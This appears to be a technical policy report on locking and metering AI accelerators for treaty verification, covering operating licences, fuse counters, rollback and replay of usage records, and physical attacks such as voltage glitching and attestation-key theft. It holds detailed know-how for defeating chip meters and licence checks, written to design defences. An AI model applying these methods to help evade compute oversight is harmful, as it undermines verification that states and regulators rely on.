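When the chip starts, it verifies its firmware and looks for a licence in its non-volatile memory. It accepts the licence only if

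- the identity in the file matches its own,
- the licence number is higher than any it has used before,
- the allowance is reasonable (a negative number, for example, is not), and
- the signature matches the regulator's public key.

The chip then records the licence number as used, adds the allowance to its meter, and starts work. Because it records the number first, a holder cannot reuse the licence by cutting the power halfway through. The meter counts down as the clock runs. At zero, the chip stops and checks for another licence. If there is none, it reports this and does not compute.

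The identity field stops a holder from unlocking thousands of chips with one licence, and the number stops the holder from using one licence forever. Neither check needs an internet connection, so the owner of an isolated data centre could collect the identities of its chips, email them to the regulator and load the licences by hand.

### Closing the lock at departure

A chip in this design loses its remaining allowance at power-off, so the holder has no stored balance to use during the journey or to restore from a copy. But unused licences are ordinary files, and the chip would accept one the next time it started.

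Inspectors can use the licence numbers to cancel licences. Suppose a chip is partway through licence 46 and the holder also has an unused licence, number 47. The transfer could go as follows.

1. The regulator stops issuing licences for every chip on the transfer list.
2. The inspectors remove licence 47 from the chip's memory, load a licence numbered 48 with an allowance of one clock cycle, and restart the chip. The restart wipes out the rest of licence 46. The chip records number 48 as used and stops almost at once.
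3. The chip signs a report with the inspectors' nonce. The report gives the highest licence number used, the firmware version, and the oldest firmware version that the chip will still accept.
4. The inspectors watch the power go off and seal the crates.
5. At arrival, other inspectors start the chip, check that it refuses to compute, and ask for a second signed report. If the highest number is still 48, the regulator issues licence 49.

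The holder may have kept a copy of licence 47, but the chip will refuse it because 47 is lower than 48. This refusal depends on the chip's record of used numbers, so a holder who can restore an older record can reuse old licences. The third item in the report matters because the manufacturer has also signed older firmware with no licence check. Petrie recommends raising the chip's minimum firmware version when the owner installs the licensing firmware, then verifying by attestation that the change took effect.

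A holder could bypass the licence check, then restore it before delivery so that the chip looked locked. The usage meter should therefore keep counting whether or not the chip has a valid licence. If the meter shows six days of use and the licence record shows none, inspectors know that the lock failed.

### Licences saved for later

An owner could also save licences over months, which Petrie calls stockpiling. One saved licence of 10¹⁵ cycles per chip would cover all six days of secret operation in the flood example. With one saved licence each, 46 H100s could perform 10²² FLOP.

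Petrie suggests that, before issuing more licences, regulators demand an attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones. If the regulator issues licence 48 only after seeing a signed report that the chip has started licence 47, the chip never has more than one spare licence. One spare is worth allowing because without it the chip would stop whenever a renewal arrived late. At a supervised departure, the one-cycle licence would cancel the spare.

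The record of used licences needs memory that the holder cannot rewrite. Petrie proposes spare eFuses, which are scarce. If each licence burns one fuse, 200 fuses would allow about three and a half years of continuous running at 10¹⁵ cycles per licence. But every restart also uses up a licence, so a chip that restarted once a day would run out in 200 days. Allowing more cycles per licence saves fuses only if the chip seldom restarts, and it makes each licence kept for later more valuable to a cheat.

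### Asking permission at every start

For chips without suitable memory, Petrie describes a variant that stores no licences. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing random data. The owner sends the request to the regulator, which signs it, and the chip then runs for a set number of operations before it has to make another request.

This version suits transport better. A signed answer works only for the chip's latest request, and the chip loses that request when it loses power, so the holder cannot stockpile answers. The regulator also knows which chips are in transit and can refuse their requests. Petrie suggests answering requests from authorised chips immediately, which in practice means automatically, so the signing system needs a record of each transfer before the chips leave. Otherwise it might unlock 3,000 accelerators that are supposed to be in transit.

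The drawback is that a chip can't restart without contacting the regulator. If a storm cut off a data centre's electricity and its outside connection, the chips couldn't restart until the connection came back, even if the electricity returned first.

### Limits by use and limits by date

A regulator could instead issue a licence that expires on a given date. It would lapse even if nobody attended the departure, but the chip needs the current date to enforce it. An accelerator that has been in a crate for a month has no record of the date, and if it reads the date from its host, the holder can set the host's clock to any date.

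One solution is a clock with its own battery. A typical quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by about ten minutes a year, which is accurate enough. Protecting the clock is harder. The holder could disconnect the battery, set the clock back, or replace the crystal with a slower one, so the clock would need to be inside the chip's package or another protected enclosure, and the chip would have to treat any interruption as the end of its licence. If the battery ran down in a warehouse, an honest owner's chip would then be locked until the regulator issued a new licence.

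The chip doesn't need a clock that runs throughout a supervised transfer if the inspectors wait until its licence has expired and then give it a signed message with the current time. The chip would store this as the earliest time it will accept. If the licence expired at noon on 1 June and the chip has stored a signed time of 1 p.m. that day, a genuine time message from before noon can't make the licence valid again. The stored time needs the same protection against rewriting as a licence number.

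A chip could also request the time from the regulator at each start, and the regulator would sign the time together with a fresh nonce. The chip would have to reject slow replies, because a holder could otherwise obtain a signed time on Monday and deliver it on Friday. However, if the chip needs this exchange to start, the regulator can refuse permission, so the licence's expiry date adds little.

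| Limit | What the chip needs | If nobody supervises the departure | How the holder might extend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use, with licences issued in advance | Protected memory for licence numbers | Unused licences remain valid | Save licences |
| Date | A protected clock, or a signed time at each start | The licence lapses on its date | Set the clock back or slow it down |
| Use, with a new request at each start | A way to reach the regulator | The allowance disappears when the power goes off | Keep the chip powered |

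The flood is an unsupervised departure, so licences issued in advance would be the weakest choice for it. If the chips had to request a licence at each start, the holder could avoid a new request only by keeping them powered from the old building to a new one, using batteries or generators on the trucks. This would be awkward for 375 servers but feasible on a short drive. The holder could then do only as much computing as remained in the allowance. If the regulator had renewed a six-day allowance just before the flood, nearly all of it would be available. A one-day allowance would limit the same 3,000 H100s to about 10²³ FLOP, which is still as much as the draft treaty permits for post-training.

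### Thousands of small locks

A firmware lock uses a single check to decide whether the whole chip runs, so a laboratory needs to defeat only that check. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the decision over thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each would control a simple but necessary operation, such as adding numbers or routing data between parts of the chip. The chip gives wrong results if some of these operations are missing, so an attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

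Each block starts with an allowance of zero when the power comes on. It generates a 128-bit nonce using a ring oscillator, a type of circuit that also serves as a wear sensor. The chip sends the nonces from all its blocks through the owner to the licensing authority, which signs each one. Each block checks its signature against a public key hardwired into its circuit, then adds the licensed amount to its allowance. It subtracts one for each operation it performs and stops when the allowance reaches zero.

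The nonces make old licences almost useless. Suppose a million chips with 10,000 blocks each received two licences per block per day for five years. The authority would have signed about 3.7 × 10¹³ nonces. The chance that a new nonce matched any of them would be

3.7 × 10¹³ / 2¹²⁸ ≈ 10⁻²⁵.

The blocks would be small. Petrie estimates that each would need no more than 40,000 transistors, mostly for the circuit that checks signatures, which takes roughly 9,000 logic gates. Ten thousand blocks would therefore need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Communication would be harder. At 16 bytes each, 10,000 nonces come to 160 kilobytes per chip, rather than the 10 kilobytes or so that Petrie estimates. The chips in the flood shipment would need 30 million signatures before they could resume work. Petrie also recognises that the owners of isolated data centres may object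 to any outgoing data, since the nonces could conceal a leak.

The main design has a further gap when used for transport. Its nonces are random and the blocks hold no secret key, so a nonce does not identify the chip that produced it. A holder with a licensed data centre could submit nonces from the chips in the crates, claim that they came from the data centre, and leave an equal number of licensed chips idle. The holder would get no more computation in total, but some of it would happen where nobody was monitoring.

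Two of Petrie's alternative blocks would close this gap. In one, each block shares a different secret key with the authority, so a licence made for one block does not work on another. In the other, the nonce consists of the block's identity and a count of the licences it has used, stored in antifuses. Daily licences for five years would need about 2,000 antifuse bits per block. The count would also permanently record any licence used during the journey. Writing an antifuse requires a high voltage from outside the block, which an attacker might cut off, so the block should not run unless the write succeeds.

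Petrie recommends mixing several types of block on one chip, so that a flaw in one type does not unlock the rest. Nobody appears to have built any of these blocks yet. The paper presents a design without a prototype or test results, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's page *James Petrie* lists building hardware off-switches among his current projects. The blocks have to be part of the chip from the start, and new accelerators take years to design and longer to replace older ones. For the H100s in the flood shipment, a firmware lock is the only option. Petrie thought in 2024 that one could be ready within a year.

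### Whose switch it is

A verifier who can withhold licences can switch off another state's accelerators. Accepting this is a lot to ask of a government that relies on them for its economy or its armed forces. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) calls the CNAS proposal the "proposed ultimate kill switch". Nvidia rejects the idea, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes the company's promise of "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

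A third party might also find a way to use the switch. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American policy group, warns that a security mechanism on exported chips could let attackers disable them, and that the same chips are in sensitive systems in the United States and allied countries. It was criticising the Chip Security Act, which mainly concerns location, but the objection is stronger against a mechanism designed to stop chips from working. Even without an attack, a defective security block could stop a legitimate user's chip.

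The licensing key is the most valuable target. Anyone who stole it could issue unlimited licences, and anyone who destroyed every copy could disable the chips permanently. Petrie recommends storing several encrypted backups far apart and using separate keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft would not unlock every chip.

He also proposes requiring several regulators, or a fraction of them such as two thirds, to sign each licence. If a licence needs signatures from m of n regulators, a thief has to steal m keys to forge a licence, and any n − m + 1 regulators can block every licence by refusing to sign.

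| Signatures needed | Keys a thief must steal | Refusals that block every licence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |

The two right-hand numbers always add up to n + 1, so for a given number of signatories, better protection against theft makes a blockade easier. A two-out-of-three rule seems a fair compromise between two rival states and an international body, because neither state alone can disable the other's chips. It is less reassuring to a verifier who wants proof that the chips stayed dormant, because the holder's government already has one key and could license its own chips in transit if it stole or was given the international body's key.

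The verifier would be better protected if licences for chips in transit always needed its signature, while ordinary licences needed any two of the three signatures. It could then block only the 3,000 chips on a journey instead of the other state's entire stock. It could still refuse to release those chips on arrival as leverage, so the agreement would need a deadline for release and someone who could overrule a refusal.

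Long allowances are the usual answer to outages. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as alternatives when the network fails. An allowance of a month would also give a state time to negotiate if others stopped signing. A long allowance need not weaken the transport lock, because it disappears when the chips are powered off. But this also means it protects the owner only while the chips stay on, so a state that refused to sign would only have to wait for the next power failure or round of maintenance.

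The signatories also have to trust the lock. In the firmware version, the manufacturer can sign new firmware that contains a different regulator's key or omits the licence check, so the lock is only as trustworthy as the manufacturer. Petrie's blocks avoid this by fixing the public key in the circuit. The verifier must then check the factory's work, and Petrie proposes taking apart and imaging a sample of finished chips. However, nobody can replace a fixed key if someone steals the matching private key or if the agreement gains a new member.

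*FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes mechanisms that would be entirely open source, so that every party could audit them, and robust to tampering by states. The report argues that several countries could then control the chips jointly. Open source would help allay suspicions of a hidden switch, but a government would still have to accept that others could refuse to license its chips.

### The Chip Security Act and Foster's proposal

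The United States is close to requiring exported AI chips to have a security mechanism that would locate them but not lock them. A House committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. In June, Huizenga offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). It would give the Commerce Department a year to require mechanisms that can verify whether a chip has gone to a prohibited destination.

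That version states that nothing in it directs the department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025), a discussion draft from the previous summer, contains almost the same words. The clause says only that the Act does not order kill switches, although supporters at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund say that the Act forbids them. The June text also requires the department to study ways of preventing "unauthorized use" of chips, and allows it to require improved mechanisms later. A future administration might argue that an operating licence was one of these mechanisms.

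The Act is not yet law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to include it in the defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass. People familiar with the talks said the Act had changed very little, but the final text was unpublished, so it is unclear whether the kill-switch clause survived.

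In 2025 Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who has designed computer chips, told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips and to stop them from booting without a proper export licence. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsors, covers only the tracking. In November 2026 he announced that he would propose operating licences for advanced processors the following year, according to the Argentine news site Infobae. Each chip would have to verify its licence before going online.

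Foster has not yet introduced that bill. His party will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That improves the bill's chances, though the industry resisted even location checks.

If it passed, chip makers would have a commercial reason to build the lock that a treaty needs. But they would probably build it with the American government as the only licensing authority, the arrangement China would be least likely to accept. The June text of the Chip Security Act also exempts chips inside the United States, but a Chinese verifier would need the lock on those chips too.

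## Rollback and replay of usage records

The operating licence, the usage meter and the boot log all depend on records that the chip keeps while powered off and reads when it next starts. A holder can copy these records before using the chip and restore the copies afterwards, so that the records no longer reflect that use. Security engineers call this rollback, and signing the records does not prevent it.

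### An old record with a valid signature

Suppose a chip's meter reads 41,250,200 seconds when the inspectors watch it being powered off. The firmware has saved this total in flash memory, with a signature. The holder copies the flash, runs the chip for six days, which adds 518,400 seconds to the total, and then writes the copy back. When the inspectors start the chip, the firmware loads 41,250,200 and verifies the signature. It adds the 180 seconds since the inspection began and reports 41,250,380. The root of trust signs this number together with the inspectors' nonce. Both signatures are genuine, but the reported total omits the six days of use.

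A signature check would catch an altered record but not an old one, because the chip did sign the old one and nothing in it shows that a later one existed. Encryption does not help, because the holder can copy a record without being able to read it. In *Memoir*, Parno, Lorch and colleagues call such a copy "internally consistent and cryptographically sound". According to *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025), even processors with a protected area for sensitive programs protect that area only while a program is running. Once the power is off, somebody can replace the stored data with an older version without being detected.

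A holder could restore or reuse several things:

- Old firmware. The manufacturer signed it before the meter existed, so the chip may accept it, and it records nothing. The holder reinstalls the current version before delivery.
- An old counter or licence record, as in the example.
- An old attestation answer. The holder saves the signed answer that the chip gave at departure and presents it again at arrival, perhaps because the real chip is still running elsewhere. This is replay, because the holder resends an old message and leaves the chip's memory alone.

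A nonce protects only against a replayed answer, because an answer recorded earlier cannot contain a number that the inspectors chose at arrival. In the other two cases, the chip is present and signs the new nonce correctly, but the reading it signs is false.

A holder could run a chip for a year on a single licence of 10¹⁵ clock cycles by restoring the licence record 56 times. Petrie notes that signing the record of used licences would prevent simple edits but not this attack.

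### The iPhone 5c

Phones have a similar problem because they have to count wrong passcode attempts. In early 2016 the FBI could not unlock a terrorist suspect's iPhone 5c. Some experts suggested copying the phone's flash memory and restoring it after every few guesses, but the FBI's director, James Comey, told reporters that this didn't work.

*The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring* (Skorobogatov, 2016) showed that restoring an earlier copy of the phone's flash memory could undo its record of wrong passcode attempts. The phone imposed growing delays after several wrong passcodes, and its owner could set it to erase everything after ten. Restoring the flash gave Skorobogatov six new attempts every 90 seconds, so trying all 10,000 four-digit passcodes would take about 40 hours, or half that if he prepared several copies in advance. The parts cost less than $100. The phone encrypted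 its data with a key built into the processor, but he did not have to break the encryption.

The work took considerable skill. The memory's contents became corrupted more than once, and the phone would not start from a plain copy until he had worked out an undocumented part of how it used its memory. A state would have to solve such problems only once for each model of accelerator.

In some ways a usage meter would be easier to attack than the passcode. The passcode attack might need 1,667 restorations, enough to risk wearing out the flash, whereas hiding use during a journey takes one restoration per chip. However, the holder in the flood example has 3,000 chips. If each board took an hour, which is a guess, 50 technicians would need 60 hours each. If software on the host can write to the flash, a script could restore the old records without anyone touching the boards.

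Apple later moved the count out of the phone's main flash. *The Secure Enclave* describes a separate storage component, used with Apple's A12 and later processors, that has its own key, can detect physical tampering, and communicates with the processor over an encrypted and authenticated link. In devices released since autumn 2020, this component also counts passcode attempts. It raises the count before it checks the passcode, and if the count exceeds the limit, it erases a secret that the phone needs to decrypt the owner's data. An accelerator's designer could copy both ideas by raising the meter before any work starts and keeping it in a component that the chip cannot run without.

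### Firmware ratchets

A firmware ratchet stops the holder from installing old firmware. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* describes one for Caliptra, an open root-of-trust design that CHIPS Alliance says is intended for uses including data-centre GPUs. Each signed firmware version carries a security number, and fuses on the chip store the lowest number the chip will accept. Start-up code that nobody can change rejects any firmware with a lower number.

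The minimum firmware version a chip accepts can be lower than the version it is running. Suppose a chip runs version 10 with a minimum of 7, and the usage meter first appeared in version 9. The holder could install version 8 in transit, run the chip without metering, and reinstall version 10 before the inspection, and the boot record at arrival would look normal. The minimum in the signed departure report must therefore be at least 9.

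Petrie adds that an owner can exploit a security flaw in a release for as long as the minimum permits that release. This is a particular problem for stored chips. If somebody discovers a flaw two years after a chip goes into a warehouse, the verifier cannot raise the minimum without switching the chip on, but the holder can exploit the flaw immediately.

Caliptra also has a fuse, intended for chips in development, that turns off the version check. A holder who managed to burn this fuse during the journey could then install any signed firmware. Nobody could restore the fuse afterwards, so inspectors would notice the change if the signed reports at departure and arrival included the fuse's state.

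Other manufacturers cancel signing keys instead. On Intel's Stratix 10 FPGA, burning a fuse makes the chip reject everything signed under a particular key number. The H100 product brief that Petrie quotes lists both rollback protection and key revocation, so the H100 probably has some kind of ratchet already.

All these designs assume that the manufacturer has not signed special firmware with a high version number and no meter. They also don't prevent someone from replacing the meter's stored total with an older one. The ratchet ensures that approved firmware reads the total, but that firmware will accept an old total if it cannot detect that a newer one existed.

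### A budget of fuses

Storing the total in fuses would prevent this, but counting this way takes many fuses. In ordinary binary, going from 3 to 4 changes 011 to 100, which resets two bits to zero, and a burnt fuse cannot be reset. A fuse counter therefore burns one more fuse at every step. Microchip's *Anti-Rollback Counter* describes a chip that uses 255 fuses for a number that would fit in eight ordinary bits. Caliptra sets aside 128 fuse bits for its firmware version, according to CHIPS Alliance.

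A better encoding would not help much. *Ariadne* (Strackx and Piessens, 2016) protects stored data by changing only one bit of non-volatile memory per update, which the paper describes as the theoretical minimum. Rewritable memory allows that bit to change back later, but a blown fuse can't be reset, so every recorded event uses up at least one fuse and the only way to save fuses is to record fewer events.

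If every power-up burned a fuse, a chip with the tens or hundreds of spare fuses that Petrie guesses at would waste most of them on ordinary restarts that do not interest the verifier. A "sealed for transfer" command would avoid this waste. As an illustration, it could work like this:

1. At departure, the inspectors send the command and the chip burns one fuse, which raises the count from 12 to 13. An odd count means that the chip is sealed.
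2. If the chip starts with an odd count, it burns another fuse before it lets the arithmetic clock run.
3. At arrival, the chip signs the count that it found when it started. If the count was 13, nobody had started the chip since departure. If it was 14 or more, somebody had.

Each journey uses two fuses, one to record that the chip is sealed and one to record the first power-up. Storing the seal in flash would save a fuse, but the holder could then erase the seal. The holder cannot hide a run by resealing the chip, because the fuse count would be 15 instead of 13.

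CHIPS Alliance recommends using three fuses for each step and counting the step as complete if any of them reads as burnt, because a fuse is much more likely to fail to burn than to burn by itself. The table shows how long different reserves would last.

| Unused fuses | Power-ups, one fuse each | Journeys, two fuses each | Journeys, six fuses each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 3 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 | 8 |
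| 200 | 200 | 100 | 33 |

A chip with 200 fuses could move twice a year for sixteen years, even if each step used three fuses. If it had only 20, the two sides might have to reserve the seal for emergencies and long storage.

The holder might cut the power while a fuse is burning, so the chip should read the fuse back and keep the arithmetic clock off until the fuse reads as burnt. An interrupted burn cannot lower the count, and the chip can finish the burn at the next start.

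The seal suits the no-power rule but works poorly when someone has an innocent reason to start the chip. If a customs officer asks for a demonstration on the first day, the demonstration breaks the seal, and the fuses will not record anything the holder does afterwards. An inspector could travel to the chip and reseal it. Otherwise, the chip would need the transport mode that burns a fuse at every start, so that inspectors could tell one demonstration from twenty sessions.

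### Memory that shares a key with the chip

Rewritable memory can count much higher than fuses can, but the patent application *Secure Replay Protected Storage* describes ordinary flash on the board as unsafe for monotonic counters because it is too easy to reprogram.

One solution is to give the memory and the processor the same secret key. The memory accepts a new value only if it comes with a code computed from the key, so an attacker without the key cannot write an old value back. The SD Association's *Replay Protected Memory Block (RPMB)* describes a version of this for memory cards, and many phones use the same system. Winbond's *Add Multi-layer Authentication to Existing Designs with W25R* advertises flash that can replace ordinary components without changing the board. The flash has four 32-bit counters, each with its own key. A 32-bit counter that went up once a minute would take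 about 8,000 years to reach its maximum, although the flash might wear out first.

The holder must not know the key. *Exploiting RPMB authentication* (2024), a forensic study of phone memory, points out that the protection depends on how securely the device stores the key. The verifier would want to know who chose the key and who has been able to read it since, because a holder that installed the memory unsupervised could have kept a copy. A manufacturer could set the key in the factory, or the two sides could watch the chip generate it.

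The protocol must also be sound. Western Digital's *Replay Attack Vulnerabilities in RPMB Protocol Applications* (November 2020) reported a flaw in the RPMB protocol itself, which several storage standards share. CERT Coordination Center's *Replay Protected Memory Block (RPMB) protocol does not adequately defend against replay* (2020) warns that an attacker with physical access can give the processor false information about whether a write succeeded or what the memory contains. In a usage meter, the firmware might treat a new total as saved when the memory still held the old one.

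The warning concerns RPMB, and Winbond's counters use different commands. Intel's documentation for counters of this kind describes a permanent key, set during manufacture, and a working key that the device derives from the permanent one and discards whenever it loses power. Discarding the working key should make it harder to reuse messages recorded in an earlier session. An independent laboratory would still need to test the particular component before a treaty relied on it.

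### Memory inside the chip

A counter inside the processor needs no exposed link. Documentation from Trusted Firmware, an open-source security firmware project, recommends storing the counter in rewritable memory on the chip, such as embedded flash. It also requires the counter to stop at its maximum instead of returning to zero. The holder would have to open the package to change the stored value. However, embedded flash is uncommon on the manufacturing processes used for the newest accelerators, so a designer might have to put a small second chip in the same package.

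A common complaint in research on rollback is that hardware counters are slow and wear out. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) measured only 13 increments a second, which is too slow for a busy server but far more than a meter that saves once a minute would need. Wear is the bigger problem for such a meter. Parno and colleagues write that the non-volatile memory in the TPMs of the time could take about 100,000 writes. Their own system writes to it only twice per boot, and they estimate that the memory would last more than 136 years. A meter could therefore easily count power-ups, but to save a total every minute it would have to spread the writes over a larger area of memory, as in flash.

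A designer could also store the counter in volatile memory inside the chip, powered by a small battery. The counter would be difficult to copy because no separate memory component holds it. The holder can still erase it by disconnecting the battery, and Intel warns developers that some of its counters lose their stored values this way. The holder could then raise the counter from zero to its old value, as with a cleared TPM.

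A random key would work better than a counter because a holder who erased it could not recreate it. At departure, the chip would generate a private key, give the inspectors the matching public key, and store the private key in the battery-backed memory. It would have to erase the private key before the arithmetic clock could run. At arrival, inspectors would ask the chip to sign a nonce with the private key before it did any work. A missing key would mean that either somebody had used the chip or the battery had failed. This method needs no fuses, but the battery must last for years if the chip is in long storage.

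### Counters kept by other machines

Cloud operators can also defend against rollback by having other machines store the latest state. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) describes a system called ROTE, in which a group of protected programs keeps the counters and reads or updates them by majority. A server that restarts with an old record compares its count with the group's and finds that its own is too low. Parno and colleagues' Memoir, by contrast, keeps a short summary of a program's history in the server's own TPM.

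The accelerators in a shipment cannot protect one another's records from rollback. If all 3,000 are off and in the same holder's possession, the holder can restore old records on all of them. Keshavarzi and colleagues' method lets a machine recover its state from the others without a hardware counter. It tolerates rollback on any number of machines, but only if this does not happen too often, and the holder could deliberately break that condition.

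The witnesses would therefore have to be outside the holder's control, for example on servers run by the verifier. Even then, a witness has only the chip's last reported reading. Suppose that reading was 41,250,200 seconds at departure. The holder disconnects the chip, uses it for six days, restores the flash contents from departure and reconnects it. The chip reports 41,250,200 again, which matches the witness's record. The signed departure reading would have protected the verifier just as well, since both show only that the holder has not rolled the counter back below its departure value.

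With a witness, the holder can erase only the history since the witness's last contact with the chip. If there is no contact during a journey, that is the whole journey. For chips in storage with a small part kept powered, hourly contact would reduce it to an hour.

If the chip needed a fresh reply from the witness before every start, the holder could not use it without the witness knowing. But this requirement is effectively an operating licence that the chip must request each time.

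### Missing and damaged records

A holder who cannot restore an old record could destroy the current one instead, so a missing or unreadable record has to count as a failed test. A factory reset should also count as erasure. Intel's warning about lost counters covers such resets, which a technician might do for ordinary reasons.

This rule makes innocent failures a serious problem. If one record in a thousand failed, the verifier might want to ignore the three failures in the flood shipment. The risk would be small if the chips were H100s, because three H100s running 16-bit work for ten days at 40% utilisation would perform 1.0 × 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of the draft treaty's monitoring threshold. Three Rubins running 8-bit work for the same time at the same utilisation would perform 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, nearly twice the threshold. Any tolerance for failed records should therefore depend on the model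 of chip.

Keeping two copies of the record in different kinds of memory would reduce the chance of losing it by accident. If each copy fails once in a thousand journeys, and the failures are independent, both will fail about once in a million. Losing both would then be much more suspicious than losing one. The failures might not be independent in a flood, since water could damage both memories on the same board. If the copies disagree, the inspectors should use the higher total, because a holder hiding use would want to lower it.

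A sudden power cut can also make an honest record look like a rollback. Parno and colleagues describe a device that raises a protected counter and then saves a record containing the new count. If the power fails between the two steps, the newest record is one count behind the counter, and a device that requires an exact match will never resume. A meter could accept a record that is one count behind and add a full saving interval to its total. If the meter saved every minute, an honest owner would lose at most a minute of the inspection allowance, and a holder who cut the power on purpose would gain nothing.

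## Physical attacks on meters and signing keys

Fuses, protected counters and secret keys can stop a holder from restoring old records, but only as long as the chip's defences work. Researchers have broken such defences on commercial chips with physical attacks, in one case using equipment that cost less than $1,000.

### What the holder could claim

| Attack | Effect on the chip | False claim it supports |
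|---|---|---|
| Fault injection | The chip skips or misreads a check | The lock held and only approved firmware ran |
| Probing | The holder reads a secret inside the chip | None by itself, but the secret may be a key |
| Signing with a stolen key | None; the holder can sign any reading with any nonce | This is the right chip, and its meter has not moved |
| Bypassing a sensor | The meter works but no longer detects use | The meter counted nothing, so nothing ran |

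A stolen signing key is less useful if the inspectors have the real chip, because the chip will still sign its true reading. The holder also needs a way to send the false reading, such as modified firmware, a small device hidden on the board, or a dummy in place of the chip. Stealing the key that protects the meter's memory might work better. The holder could then write a lower total into the memory before delivery, and an unmodified chip would load and sign that total.

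A bypassed sensor is easier to catch, because inspectors can run a known workload for a minute and check that every meter rises by the right amount. If the holder has cut the wire between the arithmetic clock and the counter, the counter will not move. To pass this test, the holder would need a bypass that it could switch off, and adding one to finished silicon is much harder than cutting a wire.

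### Voltage faults on the Tegra X2

*The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that defeated the boot security of the Tegra X2, an NVIDIA processor for cars and other embedded uses. NVIDIA had left a hidden bootloader in the chip for its own tests, and fuses disable it in the products customers buy. The researchers briefly lowered the chip's supply voltage, which made it bypass the fuse check and start this bootloader. The bootloader accepts unsigned code, so they could then read the chip's protected start-up code and the keys that decrypt later software.

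Finding the right moment for the fault took about eight hours. After that, the attack worked within ten seconds, and usually within two. Bittner and colleagues describe their equipment as cheap and readily available. They also used leaked source code for the previous generation of the chip. A state might obtain such code by espionage.

NVIDIA repeated the experiment, confirmed the weakness, and told the team that all newer Tegra chips contain countermeasures. A firmware update could not easily fix the X2. For devices already designed around it, NVIDIA suggested covering the sensitive parts of the board with tough epoxy or metal shielding. Bittner and colleagues reply that an attacker targeting a single device could move the chip to a custom board without these obstacles.

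The result shows a limit of fuses, though it does not show that an H100 has the same weakness. The attack made the chip ignore its fuses but did not change them, so a fuse is more reliable as a record than as a lock. If a holder used a fault to get an accelerator past a fuse check, every fuse already burnt would stay burnt, and inspectors with their own power supply could still read it. The holder would instead have to prevent the burn or disturb the reading during the inspection. Bittner and colleagues warn that a small implant on the board could repeat their fault at every start, so inspectors would need to look for one.

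### The RP2350 challenge

Raspberry Pi's RP2350 microcontroller has antifuse memory and circuits that detect voltage glitches. After launching it in August 2024, the company offered $10,000 to the first person who could read a secret from the antifuses. Nobody succeeded in the first month, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports that four entries succeeded and that each received the full $20,000. Hextree, a security team the company had hired, found a fifth attack.

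| Attacker | Method | Result | Raspberry Pi's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Power fault on the antifuse memory | The chip misreads its settings and allows debugging | No fix for existing chips; likely in a later revision |
| Marius Muench | Voltage fault | The chip skips an instruction and runs unsigned code | A setting that turns off the vulnerable function |
| Kévin Courdesses | Laser pulse on the back of the silicon | The chip checks the wrong data and accepts unsigned firmware | No fix for existing chips; likely in a later revision |
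| IOActive | Imaging with an ion beam | Partial reading of the antifuses | Store secrets in a different encoding |
| Hextree | Electromagnetic pulses | The chip leaves protected memory unlocked | Settings that turn off firmware updates over USB |

All five attacks require physical access. Raspberry Pi says that Courdesses built his laser system on a limited budget, but it does not give prices for the equipment. Muench says his own entry took several months and involved many dead ends.

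IOActive's attack matters most for secrets in fuses. Engineers generally regard antifuses as much harder to read than flash, but IOActive's images showed, for each pair of neighbouring cells, whether at least one held a 1. Suppose a random 128-bit key fills 64 such pairs. On average, 16 pairs are both zeros, which the image gives away, and the other 48 each have three possible values. That leaves

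3⁴⁸ ≈ 2⁷⁶

possible keys instead of 2¹²⁸, few enough that a state could probably search them with purpose-built hardware. Raspberry Pi suggests storing each bit as either 01 or 10, so that all pairs look alike, at the cost of twice as many cells. IOActive believes that the technique applies to antifuse memories in general, but it had tested only this one.

A count of power-ups stored in antifuses doesn't have this problem, because the count isn't secret and reading it wouldn't help the holder lower it.

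Raspberry Pi later ran a second public challenge and extended that deadline too (*RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2 into extra time*). A treaty body could offer a similar prize for defeating an accelerator's meter. The prize would probably expose the weaknesses that hobbyists and universities can find, but a state that already had an attack would be unlikely to disclose it for $20,000.

### Attestation keys from servers

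Server processors from Intel and AMD have protected areas, called trusted execution environments, that isolate a program even from the machine's owner. The processor can sign a statement, called an attestation, about what runs inside. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe an October 2025 attack that extracted attestation keys from Intel servers with fully updated security. They placed a device between the processor and one of its memory modules and recorded the encrypted traffic. The encryption always produces the same output for the same data at the same address, so patterns in the traffic revealed enough of a signing calculation to recover the key.

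The equipment, most of it second-hand, cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the price of such a setup at around $170,000. With a stolen key, the team could sign false attestations without using any protected area.

The team got past NVIDIA's attestation without learning the GPU's own key. They presented a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own, while running their programs without protection. A holder might similarly present a dormant accelerator's answer as if it came from one that had been in use. Inspectors could prevent this by recording every GPU's identity at departure and, at arrival, plugging each one into a host they brought themselves.

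WireTap, a related attack on older Intel servers, also cost less than $1,000 and extracted a signing key in under 45 minutes, according to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

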